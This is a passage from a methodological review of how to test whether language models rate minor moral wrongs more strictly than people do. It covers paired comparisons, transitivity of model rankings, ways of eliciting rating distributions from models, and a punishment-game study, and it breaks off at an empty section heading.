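Checking whether the model ranks people's mildest wrongs as worse than people do is a biased test of strictness. People's four mildest wrongs have an average rank of 2.5 by definition, and their average rank for the model is 3.9, which makes the model look stricter about minor wrongs. But the model's own four mildest wrongs have an average rank of 3.25 for people, so the same test also makes people look stricter than the model. This happens whenever the two orders have different acts in the bottom four, because 2.5 is the lowest average rank four acts can have.

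The remedy is to choose the minor wrongs from a source not otherwise used in the comparison, such as ratings from a separate group of people, and then compare the ranks that the model and the main human sample give them.

Ranking acts by their average ratings also gives more weight to people who use more of the scale. Suppose three people rate two acts. Two of them give the first act −3 and the second −2, while the third gives them 0 and −4. The averages are −2 and −2.67, so the second act ranks as worse even though two of the three people think the first is. The ranking therefore still depends on stretch, which ranks were supposed to remove. Researchers can avoid this by ranking the acts within each person's ratings first, or by asking people directly which of two acts is worse.

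### Choosing the worse of two

The psychologist Louis Thurstone scaled wrongs this way in 1927. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he listed 19 offences, from vagrancy and libel to rape and homicide. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs, guessing if they had to.

These choices yield distances as well as an order. If 90% of people say that A is worse than B, and only 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B must be further apart than B and C. Thurstone assumed that the perceived seriousness of an offence fluctuates around an average in a bell curve, which gives

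P(A judged worse than B) = Φ((A − B) / σ),

where A and B are the offences' positions on the scale, σ is the standard deviation of the perceived difference between them and Φ is the same function as in ordered probit. If σ is the same for both pairs, the 90% corresponds to a distance of 1.28 and the 55% to 0.13, so the first gap is about ten times the second. The model fitted the students' answers fairly well. From the positions of seduction and forgery, for example, Thurstone predicted that 83% would call seduction worse, and 82% did.

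Thurstone saw a weakness in the argument, because he had derived the method for one person judging the same pair many times but applied it to 266 people who each judged it once. A model's repeated runs differ from a sample of people in the same way.

The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative that uses a simpler curve. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write it as

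P(i chosen over j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)),

where θ is an act's position on the scale. The distance between two acts is then the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Here is a made-up example in which people and a model repeatedly choose the worse of two acts. The last row follows from the other two.

| Choice | People | Distance | Model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
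| False rumour over lift door | 80% | 1.39 | 98% | 3.89 |
| Beaten dog over false rumour | 70% | 0.85 | 93% | 2.59 |
| Beaten dog over lift door (predicted) | 90% | 2.23 | 99.8% | 6.48 |

If people actually chose the dog over the lift door only 60% of the time, a single scale would not fit their choices. If the prediction holds, the model's scale can be compared with people's. The distances between acts are nearly three times as long on the model's scale, but this only means that its choices vary less between runs than people's choices vary from person to person. Lowering the temperature would lengthen the distances further, and they would be infinite for a model that made the same choice every time. Paired comparisons therefore still stretch the model's scale, because its choices are more consistent.

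The relative positions are more useful. The rumour lies 62% of the way from the lift door to the dog in people's ratings and 60% in the model's, so the model doesn't rate the lift door as especially close to the graver wrongs. If the rumour had been only 20% of the way along in the model's ratings, that would have been evidence that the model rates the lift door more harshly, relative to the other two acts, than people do.

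Human scales of this kind are not especially stable either. In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) gave the same 171 pairs to 260 college students about 70 years later. The new positions correlated with the old ones at .51, which means the two scales share only about a quarter of their variance, though Stone calls the similarity remarkable. Some of the changes have obvious causes. For example, students took bootlegging more seriously during Prohibition.

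### What an order cannot show

Thurstone had to set a zero for his scale, and he set it at vagrancy because the students judged it the least serious of the 19 offences. Their choices gave no reason to call vagrancy harmless, since students who thought all 19 offences were monstrous could have underlined the same words as students who thought most of them trivial. The zero is also arbitrary in the Bradley–Terry formula, where adding the same number to every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

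*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) describes this as a general problem with comparative methods, which can show that one item is better than another but not whether either is good. The paper presents three methods that may recover the missing origin, or zero point, of the scale. For moral judgments, researchers can use ranks and paired choices to test whether a model judges minor wrongs more harshly, relative to other wrongs, than people do, but not whether it judges all wrongs more harshly.

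Testing that requires a fixed reference point in the order. This could be a morally neutral act, ranked along with the wrongs. It has to be close enough to the minor wrongs that some raters hesitate over which is worse. If everyone agrees that shutting the lift door is worse than buying a cup of tea, the tea comes last in every order. People and models also have to agree that the act is neutral, which is doubtful given Grizzard's finding that models rated neutral acts as better than people did.

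The line between wrong and not wrong is probably a better reference point. A researcher can ask for a yes-or-no verdict on each act and find where in the order the verdicts change. Suppose people and a model rank ten mildly objectionable acts in the same order, but people call the worst six wrong and the model calls the worst eight wrong. The model is then stricter about the seventh and eighth, which no rank correlation would show. The original Schröder acts can't reveal such a difference because people and the model put all 14 wrongs on the unethical side.

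### Do models have a stable order at all?

All of these methods assume that the model has an underlying ranking of wrongs. Wasson and colleagues tested this by having models choose between pairs of Clifford's vignettes. They divided moral concerns into seven principles by splitting care into physical and emotional care. They then built six blocks of vignettes, ordered from most to least severe, with one breach of each principle in every block. The seven breaches in a block make 21 pairs, so each model compared 126 pairs, and it saw each pair in both orders.

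The five models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning switched off. The team measured each choice by the probabilities the model gave to the answers "1" and "2". This excluded models that don't provide these probabilities, including Anthropic's Claude.

A model's choices form an order only if they are transitive. If it picks A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, it must also pick A as worse than C. Wasson and colleagues used three standards to check this in each of the 60 sets of 21 choices (five models, six blocks, two presentation orders).

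| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Single order | The model favours the higher-ranked breach in every pair, however slightly | 36 of 60 |
| Single order, held firmly | The same, with a probability of at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of orders | The probabilities could come from drawing one of several orders each time | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with a single order in 10 of its 12 sets and a firm order in 6. DeepSeek had a single order in 9 sets but a firm order in none.

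The choices were far from random, even though the 36 sets look like a poor result, because only about one in 416 of the possible patterns of 21 choices fits any order. But a model can also produce an order that has nothing to do with the acts. If the researcher always presents each pair in the order of one list, and the model always answers "1", the choices form a perfectly consistent ranking that matches the list.

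Swapping the two options changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, though some of the changes were trivial. In GPT-5.2's ranking of the most severe block, only sanctity and authority traded places. But Llama 4's ranking of the fifth block almost reversed, with sanctity moving from first to last and loyalty from last to first. Only one of the 21 pairs, authority and emotional care, kept its order. In the other 20, the model must have favoured the same option number both times, regardless of which act it was attached to.

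When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had the same order, with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an artefact of averaging and write that the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok do not match those models' rankings in any individual set. That is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's detailed results show that GPT-5.2 gave exactly its average ranking in the fourth block, in both presentation orders.

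Averaging over the two presentation orders is reasonable, since it is the usual way to cancel a preference for one position, and the result should be closer to the model's response to the acts. Averaging over blocks is harder to defend, because the blocks contain different acts. It can also produce a cycle from sets that each have a consistent order. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 90% in one set, and the figures in another are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set fits an order, but in the average A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

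The average ranking also seems to follow severity more than principle. In the older human ratings, averaged over the six blocks, physical care has the highest average (3.15 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty (2.10). The average ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that liberty and emotional care swap places (Spearman coefficient .86). These two models order the groups of vignettes roughly as people do once the position effects cancel, though seven groups are a small basis for a correlation.

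People seem more consistent than the models, but the models faced a stricter test. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the choices of all 28 participants were compatible both with a single order and with a mixture of orders. Like the models, people rarely held firmly to one order. But researchers have to estimate people's probabilities from repeated choices, so they can attribute a small violation to chance. Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, so one pair at 49% instead of 51% could make a set fail.

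Chawla and colleagues think that several rankings may coexist in one model. They repeatedly showed seven open-weight models pairs drawn from 50 Moral Machine characters and asked which one a self-driving car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose sacrificing a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Such cycles remained when the researchers held the prompt and presentation order fixed. A mixture of several rankings and some random choices often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking did.

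This seems to conflict with the finding that 13 of 60 sets fitted a mixture, but Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, while Chawla and colleagues asked which model predicted best. The inconsistency also isn't limited to moral questions. Several language models gave inconsistent answers about which of two American cities is larger, and DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in some of its orders and forty-first in another.

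The main gap in Wasson and colleagues' evidence on minor wrongs is that each block groups acts of similar severity, with human ratings at most about a point apart. The models therefore mostly faced close calls, where an unstable order is least surprising. No model had to choose between a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats (3.6) and a mayor who says that the neighbouring town is much better (1.6). Pairs like that would help to explain compression among wrongs. A model that distinguishes the two acts but has too little room on the scale to show it should pick the cat traps as worse nearly every time, in both presentation orders, even if it rates both acts close to the endpoint. If its choice changed with the order of presentation, or it often picked the mayor, the compression would be in its judgments as well as its ratings.

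## Obtaining a distribution of ratings from a model

Models may look harsher than people partly because they give the most common human answer, which can be harsher than the average. Suppose 45% of people rate a small wrong −4, 15% rate it −3, 15% −2, 10% −1, 10% 0 and 5% +1. Their average is −2.6, so a model that always answers −4 looks 1.4 points harsher. Checking this explanation requires the full distribution of people's ratings, meaning the share who chose each point on the scale.

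### Whether small wrongs have this shape

The explanation fails for any wrong that people most often rate as mild. If most people give the lift door −2 or −3, a model's answer of −4 is harsher than both the most common answer and the average. Both of these invented distributions (in percent of participants) have exactly the average and standard deviation that Schröder and colleagues published for the lift door.

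| Commonest answer | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 41 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 26 | 36 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4o-mini's average of −3.47 would be milder than the most common answer if that answer were −4, and about half a point harsher if it were −3. Counting the answers in the team's file of individual ratings would show which answer was most common. For the lift door, that count would be more informative than any of the rescaling methods.

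### A distance between distributions

To compare whole distributions, a researcher needs a measure of how far apart they are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the answers in one distribution to turn it into the other. On a whole-number scale it is

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|,

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of answers at or below point k in the two distributions.

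In the opening example, the shares of people at or below −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 are 45%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The model's share is 100% at every point. The differences are 0.55, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and they add up to 1.40 points. This total equals the gap between the average ratings because every human answer has to move in the same direction, towards −4.

For a rater who always writes −2.6, the gap between the averages is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.38, almost the same as for the rater who always writes −4. No rater who always gives the same answer can get below 1.30, the distance for always answering −3. Most of the 1.40 therefore reflects the model's lack of spread, so a researcher interested in harshness also has to report the signed gap between averages.

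Many studies instead use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares at each point and ignores how far apart the points are. It puts the model that always answers −4 farther from people (0.55) than a uniform distribution over the nine points (0.42). The Wasserstein distance reverses that order, with 1.40 for the model and 2.60 for the uniform distribution. The Wasserstein distance makes more sense for ordered ratings, because when people answer −4, an answer of −3 is a much smaller error than +4.

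### Rating an act and forecasting people's ratings

A researcher can ask a model how wrong an act is, or how people would rate it. Both questions produce ratings on the same scale, but the answers can differ. A model may predict people's ratings well and still give stricter ratings of its own.

The best evidence on how well models predict people's ratings of small breaches comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as being in church or at a job interview. 555 Americans each rated 50 of the 555 resulting scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, a now-retired OpenAI model, to estimate each scenario's average rating. Its estimates explained 89% of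 the variance in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings. In a repeat with newer models, GPT-5's estimates were closer than the ratings of 97.8% of participants.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were giving their own opinions and had no reason to aim for the average. In the opening example, the typical answer lies 1.38 points from the average, so a forecaster who missed by one point would still beat the typical person. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That seems plausible for belching in church, but less so for moral wrongs, where people may knowingly disagree with the majority.

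GPT-4.5's forecasts weren't consistently too strict either. Among its ten largest errors, it predicted lower appropriateness ratings than people gave in four cases, such as reading in church (2.73 against 6.43), and higher ratings in six, such as kissing at the cinema (7.41 against 4.57). The researchers didn't ask the models for their own ratings, so the study can't show whether those would have been stricter than the forecasts.

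With both numbers, one could split the apparent harshness in two:

own rating − people's average = (own rating − forecast) + (forecast − people's average).

GPT-4o-mini's rating of the lift door was 1.11 points below people's average. If it had predicted that people would average −2.5, 0.97 of those points would be the gap between its own rating and its prediction, and 0.14 would be prediction error. If it had predicted −3.4, the gap would be 0.07 and the prediction error 1.04. That would suggest that the model predicts people's ratings badly, and would be little evidence that it applies a stricter standard of its own.

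### Sampling the model's own answers

The obvious way to get a distribution from a model is to send it the same prompt many times and count how often it gives each rating. This shows how the model itself rates the act, but the spread reflects only variation between runs and doesn't measure disagreement between people.

A small number of runs gives only a coarse estimate of the distribution. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version with five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Five runs can only produce shares in steps of 20%, and they will miss an answer that has a 10% probability about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The paper also describes replacing the five repeats with five paraphrases of the prompt, so that differences in wording can contribute to the spread.

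A researcher can avoid repeated sampling by reading the probabilities of the first token. If the model answers with a single token at a temperature of 1, these probabilities are the shares that repeated sampling would approach. The researcher takes the probability of each point on the scale and divides it by their total, so that the results add up to one.

On a scale from −4 to +4, the first token may not identify the rating. If a model writes −4 as a minus sign followed by a digit, the first token shows only that the rating is negative. Numbering the points from 1 to 9, or labelling them with letters, fixes this. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a large test of how well models predict human answers, gave every answer option a letter that fits in one token.

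Other obstacles are harder to remove. Some providers don't release token probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returns only those of the 20 most likely tokens (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, *Survey Response Generation*, 2025). A reply may also start with "My answer is", which puts the rating several tokens in. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities for its rating depend on that particular chain of reasoning, and a different chain might have led to a different rating. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of how well models replicate surveys, found that reasoning narrowed the distribution of answers, apparently by committing the model to a single justification.

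Token probabilities also depend heavily on how the options are ordered and labelled. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the answers and replaced their text with letters, then measured how often a model still chose the same answer. They used Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. For their largest models, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when software forced the model to write out one of the listed options. If reordering or relabelling the options changes the answer that easily, the probabilities are weak evidence of how wrong the model rates an act.

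Token probabilities can be wrong even when the prompt contains the right answer. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models to simulate flips of a coin with a stated bias. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were often far from that bias. The results were much closer when a model wrote out the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips.

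### Asking for the distribution outright

A stated distribution is a model's estimate of what share of people would choose each point on the scale. The researcher prompts the model for percentages, such as "−4: 45%, −3: 15%", checks that they add up to 100%, and usually averages several replies. Because the model is predicting other people's answers, the stated distribution can be wide even if the model would give the same rating itself every time.

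Meister and colleagues tested this on five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats or women to questions about politics, global issues and books. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's answers, so lower is better. Where several models used a method, the table shows the best and worst results.

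| Method | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Equal shares for all options | 0.36 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Always the commonest human answer | 0.71 |

A rater that always gave people's most common answer would score 0.71, which is worse than every model and about twice as bad as blind guessing. A bad score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model disagrees with people, since the model may just be giving one answer where people give several.

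The researchers also had people guess the distributions for two of the three sets of questions. People's guesses were 0.250 from the real answers on average, while GPT-4's stated distributions were closer, at 0.204. Meister and colleagues didn't find this very encouraging, because nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about what others think.

Later work mostly supports the ranking of methods. Ahnert and colleagues collected 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models to questions from four political surveys. Of eight methods, stated distributions came closest to the answers of demographic groups on three surveys and were not far behind on the fourth. On the only survey with an ordered scale, stated distributions reduced the Wasserstein distance modestly, by 0.016 from a reference value of 0.070. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities at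 all. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated distributions to compare countries because of Meister's results.

A model's choices can differ greatly from its forecasts. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B where air travellers leaving from one airport would go. When asked repeatedly for a single choice, the model picked very few destinations, but the distribution it stated was spread over many. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1, was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at 1.0, so raising the temperature doesn't turn a model's own choices into a forecast of other people's.

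Even the best forecasts leave a lot to improve. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets and scored each with

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal shares' distance from people),

using total variation distance. A perfect forecast scores 100 and equal shares score 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The leading models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, since scores rose with model size. Extra reasoning didn't help. Even the best models did worse on moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine than on ordinary opinion surveys.

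The same study suggests that instruction tuning might push models towards the most common answer. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to give helpful replies. Tuned models scored up to 40 points higher than their base versions on questions where people mostly agreed, but lower where people were very divided. The benefit disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means the answers are evenly spread. The distribution at the start of this discussion has a normalised entropy of 0.70, so tuning would probably help only a little.

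Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. A base model loses accuracy if it gives too little probability to anything people write, so it learns to cover the full range of answers. Later training rewards replies that score highly, and a model can do well by concentrating on one of them. The explanation is appealing, but some of the difference may come from the method, because the team read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to state distributions.

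### Simulated respondents and free text

Another approach is to tell the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 45-year-old Democrat, and repeat this with enough different people to form a sample. The spread of ratings then depends on how strongly the model responds to the descriptions. If it responds too weakly, everyone gives the same answer, as text-davinci-003's simulated participants did about pushing a man in front of a trolley. But too strong a response turns the participants into caricatures. In Meister and colleagues' study of books, simulated Democrats said 25% of the time that they were very likely to read a book, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

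Hu and colleagues found that all five leading models they checked predicted the answers of specific groups less accurately than those of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were, which is a concern for moral questions. But they deliberately chose questions on which groups disagree, so the drop is probably smaller on other questions.

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) also uses simulated people, but without asking them for numbers. Its data came from 57 surveys in which 9,300 people said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a personal care product. People mostly answered 4 or 5, but GPT-4o nearly always chose 3 when it had to choose a number. A smaller related model tended towards the endpoints in its moral ratings, so this result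 is another reason to doubt that models favour endpoints on every kind of question.

The team then had the model write a short statement about whether it would buy the product. They converted the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer a reference statement was, the more probability its point received. They averaged these probabilities over the simulated consumers to get a distribution. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, this distribution scored 0.88 against people's answers, compared with 0.26 for direct ratings.

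Some of that improvement may come from the conversion itself. One statement yields a probability for all five points, so a model that wrote the same sentence every time would still produce a spread-out distribution. A good match also doesn't show that the model's ratings depended on the product. Without the demographic details, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a similarity of 0.91, but its correlation with people's average ratings fell from 92% of the attainable maximum to 50%. People's averages hardly differed between products, so one generic distribution fitted nearly all of them.

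Moral wrongs differ from one another far more than shampoos do, so a generic distribution would fail on them. The method would also need reference statements for "slightly wrong" and "very wrong", and these statements would share most of their words and might have very similar embeddings. Maier and colleagues, who work at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, tested the method only on questions about products.

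### Agreement falls as people disagree more

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognise the posts. Each dilemma came with about 32 human verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They asked each of ten models for the same number of verdicts, and measured the absolute difference between the share of human verdicts and the share of model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable.

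The difference between models and people averaged 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. Telling models to answer as forum members of a certain age and gender did no better than plain prompts to the GPT models. Mixing verdicts from all the models reduced the difference to 0.22. Models were close to people when at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixture.

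A model that always gave the majority verdict would show the same pattern. Its difference would be 0.05 on a dilemma where 95% of people agree and 0.45 on one where 55% do. The GPT models' difference of 0.34 is smaller than 0.45, and part of it is chance, because two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by 0.10 on average. The decline is therefore consistent with models tending to give the most common answer, and they need not have unusual views about close cases.

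The absolute difference of 0.34 also does not show whether the models were strict, since they could have condemned behaviour that many people excused, or the reverse. The signed difference would distinguish the two, and anyone with the verdicts could calculate it.

Russo and colleagues also compared the values that models and people cited to explain their verdicts. The models' ten most-cited values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2%. When the researchers gave a model values to reason from, sampled by how often people cited them on similar topics, alignment improved by 64.3%. This may be a good way to imitate a varied group of people, but because the prompt includes human data, it can't show how strict the model is without that data.

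### Comparisons with the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries whether various acts can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026, *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*) asked GPT-4o-mini 13 of these questions in the languages of the original interviews. They asked each question ten times per language and compared its average ratings with those from the survey and its European counterpart, the European Values Study.

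The model's answers on dodging fares, cheating on taxes, claiming benefits without entitlement and taking bribes were near 1 in almost every country, and in most countries they were clearly stricter than people's average. But the model was generally more permissive than people on political violence. Its answers on abortion, divorce and other personal matters clustered around Western averages. These results are harder to interpret because the paper calls the answers too restrictive for other countries in one place and implies that they were too permissive in another.

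Fare dodging is about the closest act in these surveys to shutting a lift door on a neighbour, but Vicario and colleagues compared only averages. Because the surveys record individual answers, researchers could also compare the model's answers with the most common answer in each country.

A second reason to be cautious about those ratings is that the survey asks whether an act can be justified, not how wrong it is. Someone can believe that dodging a fare is never justified and still think it trivial. Answering 1 to both fare dodging and bribery is therefore not evidence that a respondent compresses the difference between minor and serious wrongs.

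Older, smaller models gave the opposite result. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 and several other models with fewer than a billion parameters. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable), the survey's average was −0.58, while the models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The models' scores also varied less, with variances of 0.004 to 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the survey. These are variances between countries' averages, so they do not measure how much individuals disagree.

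The leniency is doubtful too, because Mohammadi and colleagues calculated the models' scores from sentence probabilities instead of asking the models for ratings. They took pairs of sentences, one saying that an act is always justifiable in a country and the other that it never is, and subtracted the log probability of the unfavourable sentence from that of the favourable one. They did the same with pairs such as "right" and "wrong" and averaged the results. If the published scores are plain differences, the highest, 0.47, means the favourable wording was about 1.6 times as likely. That could reflect how common the phrases are in ordinary text, and there is no reason to expect a step on this measure to equal a step on the survey's scale. They also counted missing survey answers as 0, below the lowest real answer of 1, which makes people look slightly stricter than they were.

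### A test for minor wrongs

No published study seems to have asked a model to state a distribution of wrongness ratings for minor wrongs and compared it with the model's own ratings of the same acts. Strimling and colleagues came closest, but they asked only for forecasts of average ratings, and the ratings were of appropriateness instead of wrongness. Such a study would take fairly few resources.

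A researcher could mix about 60 minor wrongs, chosen using ratings from a separate group of people, with some neutral acts and grave wrongs. Some acts should be newly written, since a model may have seen published ones along with their ratings. The scale should have whole numbers and labels that fit in one token. Of about 400 participants, half would rate how wrong each act is, and the other half would predict what percentage of people choose each point on the scale.

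The researcher would ask the model the two questions in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the other. They would vary the wording and the direction of the scale, run each version many times, and publish the full counts for both people and the model. With 200 raters per act, sampling error alone would put two human samples from the opening example about 0.16 points apart in Wasserstein distance, so a model within that distance would match the human ratings as well as a second survey would.

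| Model's own rating | Model's stated distribution | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people's commonest answer | Close to people's | The gap comes from averaging people's answers |
| Harsher than people's commonest answer | Close to people's | The model applies a stricter standard than it attributes to people, or uses the scale differently for its own ratings |
| Harsher than people's commonest answer | Too harsh as well | The model misjudges how people use the scale or how wrong they find the act |

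The human forecasts are needed because people, too, may rate an act differently from how they expect others to rate it. Suppose a model rates the lift door −3.5 and forecasts an average of −2.4, while people rate it −2.4 and forecast −1.9. The model's rating is 1.1 points harsher than its forecast, but people's ratings are 0.5 points harsher than theirs, so only 0.6 points would be peculiar to the model. If that figure were larger for minor wrongs than for grave ones that could still be rated more harshly on the scale, it would be the first evidence from distributions that models are especially harsh on minor wrongs.

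## Testing strictness without a rating scale

If models look harsh only because of how they use numbers, they should stop looking harsh when the answer isn't a number. A researcher can test this by having them punish someone, answer yes or no, or choose between two actions. If they still look harsh, there must be another explanation. But no single format can settle the matter, because each has its own bias. Punishing may require giving something up, some respondents favour "yes" regardless of the question, and the order of the options can decide a choice, as it often did when models picked the worse of two breaches.

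### Paying to punish an unequal split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had people and models play a game in which an observer can punish unfairness by giving up points. Two players have earned 30 points together, and the first decides whether to divide them equally (15:15) or in their own favour (from 16:14 up to 20:10). The observer has 10 points and can give up a set amount, which varies from 0 to 9 across trials, to reduce the first player's points to zero. The six splits and ten amounts make 60 trials.

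The human observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. The models were GPT-3.5, o3-mini (a small OpenAI model that reasons before answering), DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues ran each model 1,017 times, each time giving it one participant's age, gender and psychological test scores. The results therefore show how the models act when playing particular people, which may differ from how they act without a role.

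All four models punished more often than people. The researchers used a logistic regression, which models the odds of punishing (the probability of punishing divided by the probability of not punishing). Each model's coefficient, B, measures how far the model differs from people at an average split and price. Multiplying people's odds by the model's odds ratio, which should equal exp(B), gives the model's odds.

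| Model | B | exp(B) | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.46 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.55 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.33 | about 91 million | 8.4 |

Three pairs match, apart from rounding, but DeepSeek-V3's doesn't. Its 8.4 may be a number in scientific notation that lost its exponent, since 8.4 × 10⁷ would be about the right size. A coefficient as large as 18 usually means that a model gave the same answer in nearly every trial of some kind, so the regression can't estimate the odds properly. Neither number is a reliable measure of how much more DeepSeek-V3 punished.

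Odds ratios can also make differences in how often people and models punish look larger than they are. If a typical person punished 40% of the time at an average split and price, an odds ratio of 11.7 would put o3-mini at 89%, and 44.9 would put DeepSeek-R1 at 97%. These are large differences, but DeepSeek-R1 would be punishing about 2.4 times as often as the person, not 45 times.

### The jump at 16:14

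The models' punishment jumped between the 15:15 and 16:14 splits and then stayed high and roughly flat up to 20:10, whereas people's punishment rose with the unfairness of the split. When the published coefficients are converted from standard deviations to points, each point that the first player took from the second multiplied people's odds of punishing by about 1.8, and each point that punishing cost multiplied them by about 0.75. People's odds of punishing therefore grew about tenfold between 16:14 and 20:10, and roughly two points of cost offset one point taken. The models were generally less sensitive to cost, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

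This jump is the closest the literature comes to evidence that models are strict about minor wrongs. A 16:14 split is the smallest breach the game allows, and its size doesn't depend on anyone's rating. The observer either punishes or doesn't, so the response can't be stretched toward the extremes as a rating can.

The shape of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If each person had a sharp limit, with some punishing from 16:14 upwards and others only from 19:11, the average punishment rate would still rise gradually. A model that plays every role in much the same way has only one limit, so its curve will be steep wherever that limit lies. The flat part of the curve isn't informative either, because a model that punishes nearly every 16:14 split can't punish 20:10 splits much more often. The evidence for strictness is that the models' limit lies below 16:14.

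Part of the gap comes from asking people and models, before they decided, how positive or negative they felt about the split and how strongly. Liu and colleagues left this question out of a second study. Asking it roughly doubled people's odds of punishing (B = 0.67). The effect was larger in three of the models, by an additional 4.46 for GPT-3.5, 1.71 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.03 for DeepSeek-R1. The additional effect for o3-mini was about zero.

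The emotion question's additional effect on GPT-3.5 is larger than the model's whole gap of 3.55, so without the question GPT-3.5 might have punished less than people did. Subtracting each model's additional effect removes about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's gap and almost none of o3-mini's. These figures are rough because they combine two regressions, and because people in the second study saw much more unequal splits than the models did. The second player got only 10% to 23% of the money in the splits shown to people, but at least a third in those shown to the models. Even so, the emotion question is unlikely to explain o3-mini's harshness.

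The decision to punish is also an imperfect measure of how wrong someone thinks an act was. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves the players with 0 and 14 points, which is far less equal than before. The game doesn't allow a smaller penalty, so a person could easily think the first player was a little greedy and still find it absurd to take away 16 points for claiming one more than an equal share. A model that punishes may have judged the greed more harshly, or it may have followed a simple rule that unequal splits call for punishment. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation and connect it to the "correct answer" effect.

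Cost also complicates the comparison, because a point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan to the human participants and nothing to the models. The trials in which punishment was free would give a fairer comparison, and the data are public. Even those might not generalise to other small wrongs, since Kirgis found models harsher than people on fairness but most of them milder on breaches of convention.

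### Choosing whom to spare

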